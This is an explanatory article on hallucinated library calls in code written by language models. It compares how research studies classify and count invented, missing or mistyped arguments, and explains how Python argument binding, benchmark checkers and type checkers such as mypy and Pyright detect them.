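# Hallucinated library calls in generated code: invented arguments, wrong signatures and how they are checked

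## What makes a library call wrong, and when is it called hallucinated?

A software library is a collection of ready-made code that other programs can use. A programmer who needs to fetch a web page or draw a chart usually uses a library function instead of writing the code from scratch. A line of code that runs such a function is a library call. The functions, methods and constants that a library offers to other programs make up its application programming interface (API).

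Large language models, the systems behind coding assistants such as GitHub Copilot, write many library calls. Some of these calls cannot work because the function does not exist or does not accept an input that the call passes. Researchers often call such mistakes API hallucinations, after the false statements that chatbots make in prose. They disagree about which mistakes count as hallucinations, and this affects every published figure on how common the problem is.

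### A single wrong call

A clear case comes from Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*. Their benchmark, CloudAPIBench, consists of 622 short Python tasks. Each task is a scrap of code that stops just before a call to a function of Amazon Web Services (AWS) or Microsoft Azure, two large cloud-computing providers, and the model has to write the call. One task concerns AWS's Auto Scaling service, which starts and shuts down rented servers as demand changes. A customer can have the service hold a server in a waiting state while some chore finishes. The function `complete_lifecycle_action` then lets the service go ahead. CodeGemma-7B, a code model from Google, produced this call, shown with a comment on each argument:

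```python
client.complete_lifecycle_action(
    LifecycleHookName="my-lifecycle-hook",         # accepted
    AutoScalingGroupName="my-auto-scaling-group",  # accepted
    LifecycleActionResult="CONTINUE",              # accepted
    LifecycleHookToken="my-lifecycle-hook-token",  # no such parameter
)
```

Each line inside the parentheses is an argument, a value that the call passes to the function. A parameter is the slot in the function's definition that receives the value. All four arguments here are keyword arguments, which means that each one names its parameter, so their order does not matter. A function's signature is its full list of parameters, with their order, kinds and default values. A default value is the value a parameter takes when the call passes nothing for it. If a function's definition begins `connect(host, port=443)`, a call must supply `host`, a required argument, but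 may leave out `port`, an optional one.

AWS's official reference page, *CompleteLifecycleAction*, lists five parameters for the operation: `AutoScalingGroupName`, `LifecycleHookName` and `LifecycleActionResult` are required, while `LifecycleActionToken` and `InstanceId` are optional. `LifecycleHookToken` is not on the list. It looks like a combination of two listed names, and a reader who knew the service slightly would probably accept it. It is an invented argument, meaning one passed under a name that the function does not accept in the library version concerned. Jain and colleagues class the function as high-frequency, meaning that its name appears more than 100 times in a large public collection of code.

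Fixing the call takes more than a change of name. `LifecycleActionToken` expects a unique identifier exactly 36 characters long, which the service sends out in a notification. The model's value has 23 characters. (The other three values are placeholders too, but they could be real names, and this one could not be a real token.) Deleting the line would leave all three required arguments in place, so the call would fit the parameter list. But AWS describes the function as completing the action "for the specified token or instance", and the shortened call would specify neither. The sample code in AWS's *complete_lifecycle_action*, the page for Python users, passes a proper token. In a working program the value would come from the notification:

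```python
client.complete_lifecycle_action(
    AutoScalingGroupName="my-auto-scaling-group",
    LifecycleHookName="my-lifecycle-hook",
    LifecycleActionResult="CONTINUE",
    LifecycleActionToken=token,  # 36 characters, read from the notification
)
```

The Python page gives the function's formal signature as `(**kwargs)`, Python's notation for "any keyword arguments", and lists the arguments the function actually accepts further down the page. Anyone who checked CodeGemma's call against the formal signature alone would find nothing wrong with it.

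### Five ways for a call to fail

Invented arguments are one kind of failure among several, and the kinds are worth keeping apart because each takes different evidence to spot.

The crudest kind of wrong call is to a function that does not exist. In another CloudAPIBench task, CodeGemma-7B had to look up the progress of a software upgrade on Azure. It called `get_latest_upgrade_details`, which Azure's library does not contain, instead of `get_compose_deployment_upgrade_progress`. Errors like this can be detected with just a list of the library's function names.

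To catch an invented argument, the checker needs the function's signature, because the function is real and a list of names won't reveal the error. In *LLM Hallucinations in Practical Code Generation*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the output of six models on 230 tasks from real Python projects. One of their examples is `datetime.timedelta(year=1)`. Python's `timedelta` measures a span of time in weeks, days and smaller units, and has no parameter for years. The human-written solution multiplies the number of years by 365 and passes the result as days, so, as with the AWS token, swapping in a real parameter name would not have been enough.

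Checking a call against the signature also shows whether a required argument is missing. *Identifying and Mitigating API Misuse in Large Language Models* (Zhuo, He and colleagues, 2025) gives a Java example in which the model calls `setPrivateDataDirectorySuffix` with the suffix but without the `appContext` object, which the paper says the function also needs.

Some calls use the right names but pass the wrong kind of value. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, 2026) cites a call to `random.choice`, from the numerical library NumPy, that passes a list of number pairs where the function requires a one-dimensional array. Whether a signature reveals such an error depends on how much type information it includes, and Python signatures often include little.

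Finally, a call can be valid and still do the wrong job. One program in the study by Zhuo and colleagues was meant to find the point farthest from a reference point, which requires the lengths of vectors. The model instead used NumPy's `abs`, which returns the absolute value of each number separately. The call is consistent with the documentation of `abs`, so one can only see the mistake by knowing what the programmer wanted.

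### Where the studies draw the line

Jain and colleagues use the broadest definition, sorting API hallucinations into three classes: calls to a function that does not exist, invalid usage of the right function, and calls to a real function that does not fulfil the task. By this definition, a model hallucinates if it calls `get_application_health` when the task requires `get_deployed_application_health`, even though both functions exist. Invalid usage includes both arguments that the function does not accept and wrong combinations of required and optional arguments, so invented and missing arguments are counted together. Their test does not catch wrong values, because it checks only whether the call's arguments match the function's parameters, a procedure known as binding.

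Tileria, Pârțachi and colleagues (2026), by contrast, reserve the word "hallucination" for output that contradicts a reference source. In *Hallucination Inspector*, they study models that rewrite old Android code to use newer functions, and their reference source is the API documentation. In practice, a hallucination is a symbol the documentation does not contain. This includes a real method called on the wrong kind of object, because the documentation for that kind of object does not list it. They classify a valid function or constant that is wrong for the context as "API misuse" instead. The model Codestral got 36 of 51 rewrites wrong, but only 21 of those 36 contained a hallucination.

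Tileria and colleagues label as hallucinations some calls that fall slightly outside their own definition. The hallucinations their checking tool missed include wrong argument types and calls that use a real method's name with different parameters. Every name in such a call can be in the documentation, but the combination contradicts it.

Zhuo and colleagues sort misuse into four types, adapted from older work on human programmers' mistakes. Intent misuse is calling a real function that does the wrong job. Hallucination misuse is fabricating a method or parameter. Missing item misuse is leaving out something required, and redundancy misuse is adding an unnecessary call or argument. Under this scheme a missing argument is not a hallucination, though Jain and colleagues count it as one. The scheme's written definition of hallucination also includes a method or parameter that "is not required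 for the task", so hallucination and redundancy can overlap.

Their example of a hallucinated parameter is odder. An Android app needs a list of menu titles and calls `getStringArray`, a real method that takes the identifier of a text resource stored with the app. The human-written code passes `R.array.navigation_main_titles`, but the model passes `R.array.navigation_main_menu_titles`. The model has supplied a wrong resource name as the value of a parameter that does exist. The study calls this a hallucinated parameter partly because it uses "parameter" to mean any argument between the parentheses. Resource names are defined in the app's own files, so Android's documentation wouldn't show whether this one exists. The example would fit more naturally under Zhang and colleagues' separate heading for conflicts with a project's own resources.

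Miranda-Pena and colleagues define library hallucinations as violations of the facts about existing libraries, including non-existent libraries, functions and parameters as well as wrong data types. They count them indirectly, by running the code and recording an "imaginary feature" whenever it stops with one of four Python errors: attribute error, import error, type error or module not found. An invented argument, such as `suffixes` in a call to `pd.DataFrame`, the table-building function of the pandas library, produces a type error. But so do a missing required argument, which their definition does not mention, and adding a number to text, which need not involve a library. Another of their examples, `tf.Session`, existed in an earlier version of the TensorFlow library, so whether it counts as imaginary depends on the version installed.

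Set side by side, the four treat the same faults like this:

| Failure | Jain and colleagues | Zhuo and colleagues | Miranda-Pena and colleagues | Tileria and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function does not exist | Hallucination | Hallucination | Hallucination | Hallucination |
| Invented argument | Hallucination | Hallucination | Hallucination | Does not arise: Java has no keyword arguments |
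| Missing required argument | Hallucination | Missing item | In the count, though not in the definition | No class of its own |
| Wrong type or value | Passes as valid | Hallucination if the value is made up | Wrong type: hallucination. Wrong value: only if one of the four errors follows | Made-up constant: hallucination. Real but wrong constant: misuse |
| Real function, wrong job | Hallucination | Intent misuse | Only if one of the four errors follows | Misuse |

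The classifications agree only on the first row, and other work does not settle the rest. Unlike Zhuo and colleagues, *SemanticForge* (2025) counts missing required arguments and wrong parameter counts as hallucinations, under "schematic hallucination". It has a second class, "logical hallucination", for code that compiles but gives wrong results. *AI-Generated Code Issues* (2026), a classification drawn partly from developers' conversations with models, puts non-existent functions under build errors, along with wrong file paths, and real functions called with wrong parameters under "API usage".

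*Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) proposes a more principled test, which is whether a perfect debugger could repair the code without changing what it rests on. A sorting routine with a wrong boundary passes, so it contains an ordinary error. Code that imports `torchtext.secure_tokenizers`, a module that does not exist, fails because the import itself has to go. Applied to library calls, the test would seem to make a missing argument an error, since the debugger only has to add it, and `LifecycleHookToken` a hallucination, since the name refers to nothing. The second classification is less certain, because the function and the thing the model meant to name both exist, and the repair could fairly be described as correcting a misremembered name. Dasu and colleagues treat a real function chosen for the wrong job as a boundary case. They call it an error if the function could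 meet the requirement on some reading, and a hallucination if the model claims behaviour that the function lacks, so the classification may depend on a comment written beside the call.

Gao, Fan and colleagues (2025) surveyed 60 papers in *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* and tried to unify the terminology. Their definition requires fabricated, non-existent or unsupported elements, but their categories include a program that uses bubble sort instead of merge sort. Their example of API misuse is `requests.get("url", data={"k": "v"})`, although the real function accepts the `data` argument. They also acknowledge that hallucinations remain difficult to tell from ordinary errors. On this evidence, "hallucination" is a poor category for measuring errors. "Invented argument" is a better one, because each call can be checked against the function's signature in a known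 version of the library.

### Why the published rates do not compare

The choice of definition can greatly change the reported hallucination rate for the same model output. Jain and colleagues found that 61% of calls by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, were invalid on the CloudAPIBench functions that appear ten times or fewer in public code, and they call all of these hallucinations. The figure drops to 53% if calls to real functions that did the wrong job are excluded, as Tileria and colleagues would do, and to 33% if only calls to nonexistent functions count. Zhuo and colleagues would count invented arguments but not missing ones, which would give a figure between 33% and 53%. The exact figure is unknown because the class for invalid usage includes both errors.

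Studies also use different denominators. Zhuo and colleagues collected 36,000 Python and Java completions from three models, but classified by type only those that did not exactly match the original human-written code. Their hallucination percentages therefore exclude the many calls that matched. Comparing completions with human code also adds noise, because the original may contain mistakes and a different call may be just as good. The annotators left out two standard categories, outdated and replaced functions, because an isolated snippet does not show which library version its author had in mind.

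Miranda-Pena and colleagues report that 8.1% to 40% of responses use non-existent library features. They count whole responses, so a longer program with more library calls has more chances to fail. The four-error rule also counts some failures that are hardly the model's fault. The researchers checked samples of the recorded failures by hand and, on two of their three sets of tasks, traced more than a third to unclear instructions about the code's inputs or outputs.

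Figures per file are even less comparable to figures per call. In *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code*, Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues (2026) found at least one library-related error in 84 of 100 generated files. They checked only the lines that import libraries, in code for fast-changing frameworks such as LangChain. They counted missing and unused imports as errors, although an unused import does not stop a program from running. In 25 of the files, the code imported something that does not exist.

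## How does a program tell required arguments from optional ones and test a call?

Python checks the arguments of every call before it runs the function, and a checking program can follow the same procedure without running the function. The procedure depends on how a call may supply each parameter and whether the parameter has a default value. Static tools often have to work out which function the call refers to before they can apply it.

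### Five kinds of parameter

The Python documentation for `inspect`, a standard module for examining functions and other objects, distinguishes five kinds of parameter. One definition can hold all of them:

```python
def f(a, /, b, *rest, c, **extra):
    ...
```

| Parameter | Kind | How a call supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| `a` | Positional-only (it stands before the slash) | By position |
| `b` | Positional or keyword | By position or by name |
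| `*rest` | Variadic positional | Collects leftover positional arguments |
| `c` | Keyword-only (it stands after the starred parameter) | By name |
| `**extra` | Variadic keyword | Collects leftover keyword arguments |

Most parameters in everyday Python code are like `b`. Variadic parameters, usually written `*args` and `**kwargs`, accept any number of arguments, including none.

Whether an argument is required depends on the default value. The `inspect` function `signature` returns a function's parameters, each with an attribute called `default`. If the definition gives no default value, that attribute holds a special marker, `Parameter.empty`. Python needs the marker because `None`, its usual way of writing "nothing", is itself a very common default. A few lines of code can therefore list the required parameters:

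```python
from inspect import Parameter, signature

variadic = (Parameter.VAR_POSITIONAL, Parameter.VAR_KEYWORD)
required = [p.name for p in signature(f).parameters.values()
            if p.default is Parameter.empty and p.kind not in variadic]
```

For `f` the result is `a`, `b` and `c`. Variadic parameters have no default either, so without the test on `kind` the list would wrongly include `rest` and `extra`.

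Keyword arguments can be required, as `c` is. Talin (2006) explains in *PEP 3102*, the proposal that brought keyword-only parameters into Python, that these parameters need no default value and that a caller must supply those without a default by name. A parameter written `size: Optional[int]` with no default is also required, despite the word `Optional`, which means only that the value may be a whole number or `None`.

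### Binding, step by step

Talin also describes how Python matches arguments to parameters, and the Python documentation's *6. Expressions*, the chapter of the language reference that covers calls, gives much the same account:

1. Python creates an empty slot for each parameter.
2. It places the positional arguments in the slots from left to right. Any surplus goes to the `*args` parameter. If the function has none, the call fails.
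3. It takes each keyword argument and looks for a parameter of that name. If the slot is empty, the argument fills it. If the slot is already full, the call fails.
4. A keyword argument that matches no parameter goes to the `**kwargs` parameter. If the function has none, the call fails.
5. Python fills the remaining slots with default values. If a slot is still empty and has no default, the call fails.

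An explicit `None` fills a slot like any other value, so a call can satisfy a required parameter by passing nothing useful.

In short, every argument must find a parameter, no parameter may receive two values, and the call must fill every parameter that has no default, except the variadic ones. To put this formally, suppose a call passes *n* positional arguments and a set *K* of keyword names. Leaving variadic parameters aside, let *m* be the number of parameters that can take a positional argument, *N* the set of parameters that a call can supply by name, and *R* the set of required parameters. Let *F* be the parameters that the positional arguments fill, which are the first *n* of the *m*, or all *m* if *n* is larger. The call binds exactly when four conditions hold:

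- *n* ≤ *m*, or the function has a `*args` parameter (no positional argument is left over).
- *K* ⊆ *N*, or the function has a `**kwargs` parameter (no keyword is left over).
- *F* ∩ *K* ∩ *N* = ∅ (no parameter receives two values).
- *R* ⊆ *F* ∪ (*K* ∩ *N*) (every required parameter receives a value).

Optional parameters are the ones outside *R*. Leaving one out cannot break any of the conditions.

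### One signature, six calls

Take an invented function that changes the size of a picture:

```python
def resize(image, width, height=None, *, quality=90):
    ...
```

It has two required parameters, `image` and `width`. The bare star means that a call can pass `quality` only by name. Here is what Python does with six calls:

| Call | Result |
|---|---|
| `resize(photo, 800, height=600, quality=75)` | Binds |
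| `resize(photo, 800)` | Binds, with `height` as `None` and `quality` as 90 |
| `resize(photo)` | `resize() missing 1 required positional argument: 'width'` |
| `resize(photo, 800, compression=75)` | `resize() got an unexpected keyword argument 'compression'` |
| `resize(photo, 800, 600, 75)` | `resize() takes from 2 to 3 positional arguments but 4 were given` |
| `resize(photo, 800, width=1024)` | `resize() got multiple values for argument 'width'` |

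The message for the missing argument describes `width` as "positional", although a call can also pass it by name. All four failures raise `TypeError`, and only the message distinguishes them, so Miranda-Pena and colleagues' count of exceptions combines them.

A checker can get these verdicts without running `resize`. `signature(resize).bind(photo, 800)` returns a record matching each argument to a parameter, and raises `TypeError` if the call does not fit. The record holds only the arguments supplied in the call. According to the Python documentation, a separate method, `apply_defaults`, adds the default values, so a checker can tell a `quality` of 90 that the model wrote from one that Python filled in.

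Error messages are unreliable for sorting errors, because running a call and binding it can give different messages. slavkostrov (2021) reported such a case to Python's developers, using the function `foo(a, /, b=1, **kwargs)` and the call `foo(a=1)`. Since `a` is positional-only, the keyword `a` ends up in `kwargs` and the parameter `a` stays empty. Running the call gave an error about a missing argument, whereas `bind` gave one about a positional-only parameter passed by keyword, and both messages fairly describe the same mistake.

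A call with two faults causes a similar problem. `resize(photo, compression=75)` leaves out `width` and invents `compression`. When Python runs the call, the error is about `compression`, because Python checks keyword names before it checks for missing arguments. `bind` checks for the missing `width` first and reports that instead. A study that sorts failures by their first message would count this call as an invented argument or a missing one, depending on which method it used.

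The `bind_partial` method in `inspect` gets around this. It works like `bind` but lets a call omit required arguments. If `bind_partial` rejects a call, an argument either fits no parameter or fits one that already has a value. If only `bind` rejects it, the only fault is a missing argument. To catch both faults in one call, a checker can also compare the list of required parameters with the arguments supplied. Jain and colleagues could have split their class of invalid usage this way.

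Other tools classify these errors differently. A test file in Debian's source archive for Jedi, a library that analyses Python code, includes the call `simple(1, a=1)` to a function whose only parameter is `a`. The file labels the error "too many arguments", whereas Python reports that `a` received two values. Counts by error type are therefore comparable only between studies that use the same checker.

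In Python 3.13, `bind` accepted the call `fun(x=1)` to a function defined as `fun(x, /, **kwargs)`, although Python itself rejects that call (dfremont, 2025, *Signature.bind allows certain positional-only parameters as keywords*). Python's developers merged a fix three days after the report (jacobtylerwalls, 2025, *gh-130164*). The bug affected an unusual kind of signature, so it probably distorted few results, but a study that relies on `bind` should state the versions of both Python and the library.

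`bind` cannot check calls to some functions. Many of Python's built-in functions are written in C, and some of these provide no information about their parameters, so `signature` raises an error. According to the Python documentation, a built-in function may also have parameters that are named only in its documentation. A call that uses such a name as a keyword fails, even though it looks correct according to the manual.

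### The stub test in CloudAPIBench

AWS's Python functions have the formal signature `(**kwargs)`, which accepts any set of keyword arguments. For CloudAPIBench, Jain and colleagues therefore tested calls against signatures they had rebuilt from documentation, a measure they call "valid API invocation".

For each function they made a stub, a dummy with the right parameters and no working code. The AWS stubs came from `mypy_boto3_builder`, a tool that generates such declarations for the whole library, and they describe version 1.34.108. For Azure, the researchers extracted functions and their documentation from the library's source code. A stub for the `complete_lifecycle_action` function discussed earlier would look roughly like this:

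```python
def complete_lifecycle_action(*, AutoScalingGroupName, LifecycleHookName,
                              LifecycleActionResult,
                              LifecycleActionToken=None, InstanceId=None):
    ...
```

The `None` defaults only mark the last two arguments as optional. CodeGemma's call does not bind to this stub because the stub has no parameter called `LifecycleHookToken` and no `**kwargs` to accept it.

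The researchers cut each model's output after its first function call and tried to bind that call to the stub for the function the task required. They counted the call as valid if it bound. For the few tasks that more than one function could solve, they listed the alternatives by hand and accepted a call that fit any of them.

The test takes little compute and needs no cloud account, but it checks only the names and number of arguments. It ignores their types and values, so `LifecycleActionResult=7` binds. It reflects the programmer's intent only in part: a call to the wrong function fails, but a call that passes `"ABANDON"` where the programmer wanted `"CONTINUE"` still binds. If the stubs are accurate, the share of valid calls is an upper limit on the share that would work.

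### Gorilla's tree matching

An earlier benchmark did almost the opposite, checking a few values closely and ignoring most of the signature. In *Gorilla*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a model to write calls that load ready-made machine-learning models from three online collections. Their dataset, APIBench, has 1,645 such calls. They chose not to run test cases because too many answers can be right. For example, more than 40 models in the dataset can classify an image, and a test could not easily show whether the generated call was equivalent to the reference call.

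Instead they compared syntax trees. A syntax tree represents a piece of code as nested parts, with the call at the top and the function's name and arguments below it. The checker turns the model's output into a tree and looks for a matching entry in the dataset. For each function the researchers chose in advance which arguments had to match. With `torch.hub.load`, the function that loads a model from the Torch Hub collection, these were `repo_or_dir`, which says where the model is stored, and `model`, which gives its name. Their worked example is:

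```python
torch.hub.load('pytorch/vision:v0.10.0', 'densenet121', pretrained=True)
```

The checker matches the function, the source and the model name. It ignores `pretrained=True` because that argument is optional, so a call without it would get the same score. But `pretrained` is false by default for this model, so leaving it out loads an untrained network.

The method would apparently miss an invented argument too. It compares only the chosen arguments, so adding `pretrained_weights=True`, for example, would not affect the match. Unlike binding, it does catch a wrong value in an argument it compares. In one example from the version that Patil and colleagues published in 2024, GPT-4 calls `torch.hub.load` with `'asr'` as the model name. The function and its parameters all exist, but the repository named in the call has no such model.

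The paper labels this an "API argument hallucination", but formally defines hallucination as a call that matches no entry in the dataset, or "invoking an entirely imagined tool". Using a real tool incorrectly counts as an error. The accuracy, hallucination and error rates add up to 100%. Each entry in the dataset is in effect one loadable model, so a "hallucination" here usually means that the call asks for a model the dataset does not contain. The hallucination rate is therefore weak evidence of how often parameter names are invented.

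In the 2023 results, the Hugging Face scores for Gorilla and the other models come from different tests. Patil and colleagues applied the matching rule only to Gorilla. They checked the other models only on whether they named the correct domain, meaning the general type of task, because the dataset covered only some of the Hugging Face collection.

### The Berkeley checker

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (2025) describes a widely used benchmark, hosted on the Gorilla project's website, that also works on syntax trees. The model receives a plain-language request and descriptions of the available functions, and has to write a suitable call, so it does not have to remember the library as it does in CloudAPIBench. The syntax-tree method can extend to thousands of functions because it does not need a working copy of them.

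The checker compares the model's call with the function's description and an answer key that lists the acceptable values for each argument. A call fails if it omits an argument that the description marks as required. It also fails if it passes an argument that is missing from the description or the key, so an invented argument is always an error. Omitting an optional argument is an error too, even though Python would accept it, unless the key lists an empty string among the acceptable values. This rule makes sense for a benchmark about following requests, because a user who asks for the temperature in Celsius won't get it if the call omits an optional `unit` that defaults to Fahrenheit.

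Llama Stack's *feat*, a 2025 code change that added the benchmark to Meta's toolkit for building AI applications, includes a parser for models' Python calls that records keyword arguments but drops ordinary positional ones. `resize(photo, 800)` would reach the checker as a call with no arguments and fail because `image` is missing, even though the call is valid Python. This parser suits a test in which models write every argument by name, but it would work poorly for checking ordinary programs.

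The same code handles tasks in which none of the available functions fits and the right response is to make no call. It counts any output it cannot parse as no call, so a garbled call gets the same credit as a sensible decision not to make one.

### Separating illegal arguments from wrong ones

*Benchmarking Web API Integration Code Generation* (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, 2025) separately measures arguments that a function does not accept and acceptable arguments that the task did not call for. A single verdict of valid or invalid would not distinguish the two. The paper's benchmark, WAPIIBench, has 395 tasks that involve sending requests to four online services, including Slack and Google Calendar. The generated JavaScript code calls a general-purpose function for web requests. That function's signature does not help in checking the arguments that matter, because the online service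 defines them.

The researchers run the code in an environment that intercepts each request before it leaves the computer. They compare the request with a correct one and check it against the service's OpenAPI specification, a machine-readable list of the operations and arguments that the service accepts. They call an argument "illegal" if the specification does not permit it for that operation. Permitted arguments can still be wrong for the task, and the benchmark scores argument names and values separately.

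One task asks for a new calendar named "Example Calendar" in the Los Angeles time zone. The correct request has two arguments, `summary` (the name) and `timeZone`. Code that sent only `summary` would contain nothing illegal. Its argument precision, the share of its arguments that are correct, would be 100%, but its argument recall, the share of the correct arguments that it supplied, would be 50%. If the code also sent an invented `zone` argument, that argument would be counted as illegal and precision would fall to 50%.

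The four checkers can give quite different verdicts on the same fault:

| Fault | Jain and colleagues | Patil and colleagues | Berkeley leaderboard | Maninger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optional argument omitted | Passes | Passes | Passes if the answer key allows it | Lowers recall if the task calls for it |
| Required argument missing | Fails | Fails if it is one of the chosen arguments | Fails | Lowers recall |
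| Invented argument | Fails | Not compared | Fails | Illegal |
| Accepted argument, wrong value | Passes | Fails if it is one of the chosen arguments | Fails | Lowers value accuracy |

The stub test and the OpenAPI check measure invented arguments most directly, because both compare the argument names in the call with those the function or service accepts. The Berkeley checker also catches invented arguments, but its overall score combines them with wrong values and with omissions that Python allows.

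### Functions that accept any keyword

All these methods depend on a correct list of parameters, which a function with `**kwargs` does not supply. In an example from the Python documentation, a function defined as `f(a, b=1, *pos, **named)` receives the call `f(a=2, x=4)`. The call binds even though the function has no parameter called `x`, and `x` goes into `named`. The function's body then determines how `x` is handled.

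The function may look the name up and use it. It may pass the whole collection on to another function, which then accepts or rejects the name. Or it may never look at the name at all, as in this invented example:

```python
def draw_line(points, **style):
    colour = style.get("colour", "black")
    ...
```

The call `draw_line(points, colour="red")` draws a red line, but with the American spelling, `draw_line(points, color="red")` binds, runs without error and draws a black line. This is the worst outcome for anyone who relies on running the code to find invented arguments, because the only evidence is the wrong colour.

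Libraries commonly pass arguments on to other functions. In the Gorilla example, `pretrained` is not a named parameter of `torch.hub.load`. That function collects it and passes it to the function that builds the chosen model, so the acceptable names depend on another argument, the model's name. If a name is wrong, the error may mention a function that does not appear in the programmer's code. AWS's library also accepts any keyword at first, then checks the names against its own description of the service and rejects unknown ones before sending the request.

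A decorator wraps one function in another. The wrapper often has the signature `(*args, **kwargs)` and passes everything to the original function. If the wrapper identifies the original, `signature` reports the original's parameters by default. This is usually more useful than the wrapper's own signature, but it can be wrong if the wrapper adds or removes arguments.

When a function accepts `**kwargs`, a checker can look up the argument names in the documentation, as Jain and colleagues did, or trace where the function passes the collected arguments. If it can do neither, it should report the call as undecided, because accepting the call would hide any invented arguments, and treating every unlisted name as invented would produce false alarms wherever the documentation is incomplete.

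### Overloads and arguments needed together

Some functions are overloaded, meaning they have several alternative signatures. The Python documentation lists two for `athrow`, a method that raises an error inside a paused piece of code. One takes a single `value`. The other takes a `type`, optionally followed by a `value` and a `traceback`. This second signature has been deprecated since Python 3.12, so a future version may remove it.

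A checker should test whether a call binds to at least one of the listed signatures. Merging them into one is simpler but lets bad calls through. For example, the shorter form of `athrow` requires `value`, while the longer form requires `type` and makes `value` optional. No parameter is required in both forms, so a merged signature that required only what both require would accept `athrow()` with no arguments, which neither form allows.

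Overloads can also express a requirement that involves several arguments together. For example, AWS's description of `complete_lifecycle_action` implies that a call must include either `LifecycleActionToken` or `InstanceId`. An ordinary signature cannot express this because it marks each parameter as required or optional on its own. Two stubs could, one requiring the token and the other the instance ID, and a call that bound to neither would fail. The number of stubs grows quickly when a function has several such conditions, so a checker may do better to test the conditions directly.

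### Optional in the signature, required in fact

Sometimes a function's signature and its documentation disagree about whether an argument is required. For Azure's `delete_blobs`, which deletes stored files, the specification that Jain and colleagues drew from the documentation lists `blobs` as required. In the library's code the parameter is the variadic `*blobs`, so Python accepts a call with no files. The documentation is the better guide here, since such a call has nothing to delete.

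Copying the documentation's list into a stub can still introduce a new error, because the stub has to keep each parameter's kind as well as its name. If the stub made `blobs` an ordinary parameter, it would accept the call `delete_blobs(blobs=names)`. But a call cannot fill a variadic parameter by name, so the real function would put the argument into its `**kwargs` and again have no files to delete.

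A library can also enforce requirements that are not in a function's signature. The Supermodel Tools page *test_multiple_params()* reproduces a test from Anthropic's Python library. The function in the test has three parameters, `a`, `b` and `c`, which all default to an empty string. By the rule above, all three are optional and an empty call binds. But a decorator called `required_args` lists all three and checks for them on every call, and the test checks that an empty call raises an error beginning "Missing required arguments". A checker that reads only default values would pass a call that is certain to fail, so it also needs the decorator's list or documentation that repeats it.

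## How much can type checkers and other static tools catch?

Binding requires the function's signature to be known already. A static tool, which examines code without running it, first has to work out which function a call refers to, and static tools miss many errors at this step.

### Finding the function

To check the call `pd.read_csv("sales.csv")`, a tool has to find the line `import pandas as pd` to determine that `pd` stands for pandas. If the file instead contains `from pandas import read_csv as load`, the same call is written `load("sales.csv")`, which doesn't mention pandas at all. The tool also has to detect whether the program later defines its own `load`, because from then on the name refers to that definition.

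Methods take more work. Which function a method call runs depends on the type of the object before the dot, and Python programs often leave that type unstated. In this invented example, a program reads a table of sales and tries to sort the prices:

```python
table = pd.read_csv("sales.csv")
prices = table["price"]
prices.sort_values(by="price")
```

`read_csv` returns a `DataFrame`, the pandas type for a whole table, but selecting one column gives a `Series`, which has its own `sort_values` method. The `DataFrame` method uses `by` to specify which column to sort on. The `Series` method has no such parameter because there is only one column, so the call fails. Changing the second line to use `table[["price"]]`, with an extra pair of brackets, would return a one-column table and make the call valid. A tool can determine whether `by` is valid only if it tracks the types through all three lines.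 Miranda-Pena and colleagues cite this switch between table and column as an example of why static tools miss errors.

Sometimes an object's type depends on a value. The `client` in the earlier AWS example comes from `boto3.client("autoscaling")`. The same function creates the client for every AWS service, and the service name passed to it determines which methods the client has. A static tool can infer the type only if it has a list matching each service name to a type.

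### What mypy and Pyright report

Type checkers are static tools that work out the type of each expression in a program and look for conflicts. Two widely used ones for Python are mypy, which Jukka Lehtosalo started in 2012, and Microsoft's Pyright. Both resolve the function and then apply much the same binding rules as Python itself. For two of the faulty calls to the invented `resize` function, they report:

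| Call | mypy | Pyright |
|---|---|---|
| `resize(photo, 800, compression=75)` | `Unexpected keyword argument "compression" for "resize"` | `No parameter named "compression"` |
| `resize(photo)` | `Missing positional argument "width" in call to "resize"` | `Argument missing for parameter "width"` |

Each message also carries a code. According to mypy's *Error codes enabled by default*, `call-arg` covers both the number and the names of arguments, while wrong types have a separate code, `arg-type`. Pyright's equivalent of `call-arg` is `reportCallIssue`, which the conversion guide for Pyrefly, another type checker, splits into missing arguments, wrong counts and unexpected keywords. Because the mypy and Pyright codes also cover missing arguments, counting invented ones requires reading the messages. A count of `call-arg` errors would also leave out invented arguments in some calls to overloaded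 functions, because mypy uses `call-overload` when a call fits none of the alternative signatures.

General code checkers look for the same fault. Pylint's *unexpected-keyword-arg / E1123* and CodeQL's *Wrong name for an argument in a call* both describe checks for keywords that match no parameter. CodeQL's developers rate their check's precision as "very-high". According to the CodeQL page, if the name is clearly different from every real parameter, the programmer may have chosen the wrong function, in which case renaming the argument would not help.

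The two type checkers differ in how much code they examine. Pyright's documentation explains that mypy by default skips any function without type annotations, the optional notes that state what types a function takes and returns. Consider this one:

```python
def make_thumbnail(photo):
    return resize(photo, 800, compression=75)
```

Pyright reports the invented argument, but mypy reports nothing by default because `make_thumbnail` has no annotations. The option `--check-untyped-defs` makes mypy check the function's body. Even then, mypy never infers what an unannotated function returns, so it cannot check methods called on the returned object. Pyright infers the return type from the function's `return` statements.

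### Where the signatures come from

Type checkers don't run the library, so they need a written record of its signatures. Some libraries include type annotations in their own code. Python's *Distributing type information*, part of the language's typing specification, requires these libraries to include a marker file named `py.typed`. For others, people write stubs like those Jain and colleagues used. Volunteers maintain many of these in a shared collection called typeshed. According to mypy's *Using installed packages*, many packages do not support type checking yet, and users may have to install stubs for them separately.

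When mypy finds neither stubs nor a `py.typed` marker for a library, it reports an import error and gives the whole module the type `Any`, on which it accepts every operation. In an example from mypy's documentation, importing a module that does not exist produces an error, but the call `does_not_exist.foobar()` passes and its result is also `Any`. If users silence the import error with a setting, mypy can report no errors in a program full of invented arguments for that library.

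Pyright can also use a library's ordinary source code, if a setting allows it. Pyright's *import resolution* lists this source last, after separate stub packages, then stubs that come with the library, then annotations in a library with the marker. The source of a Python function shows its parameter names even if nobody has annotated it, and a tool needs only those names to spot an invented argument. Functions written in C have no Python source, so Pyright still depends on stubs for those.

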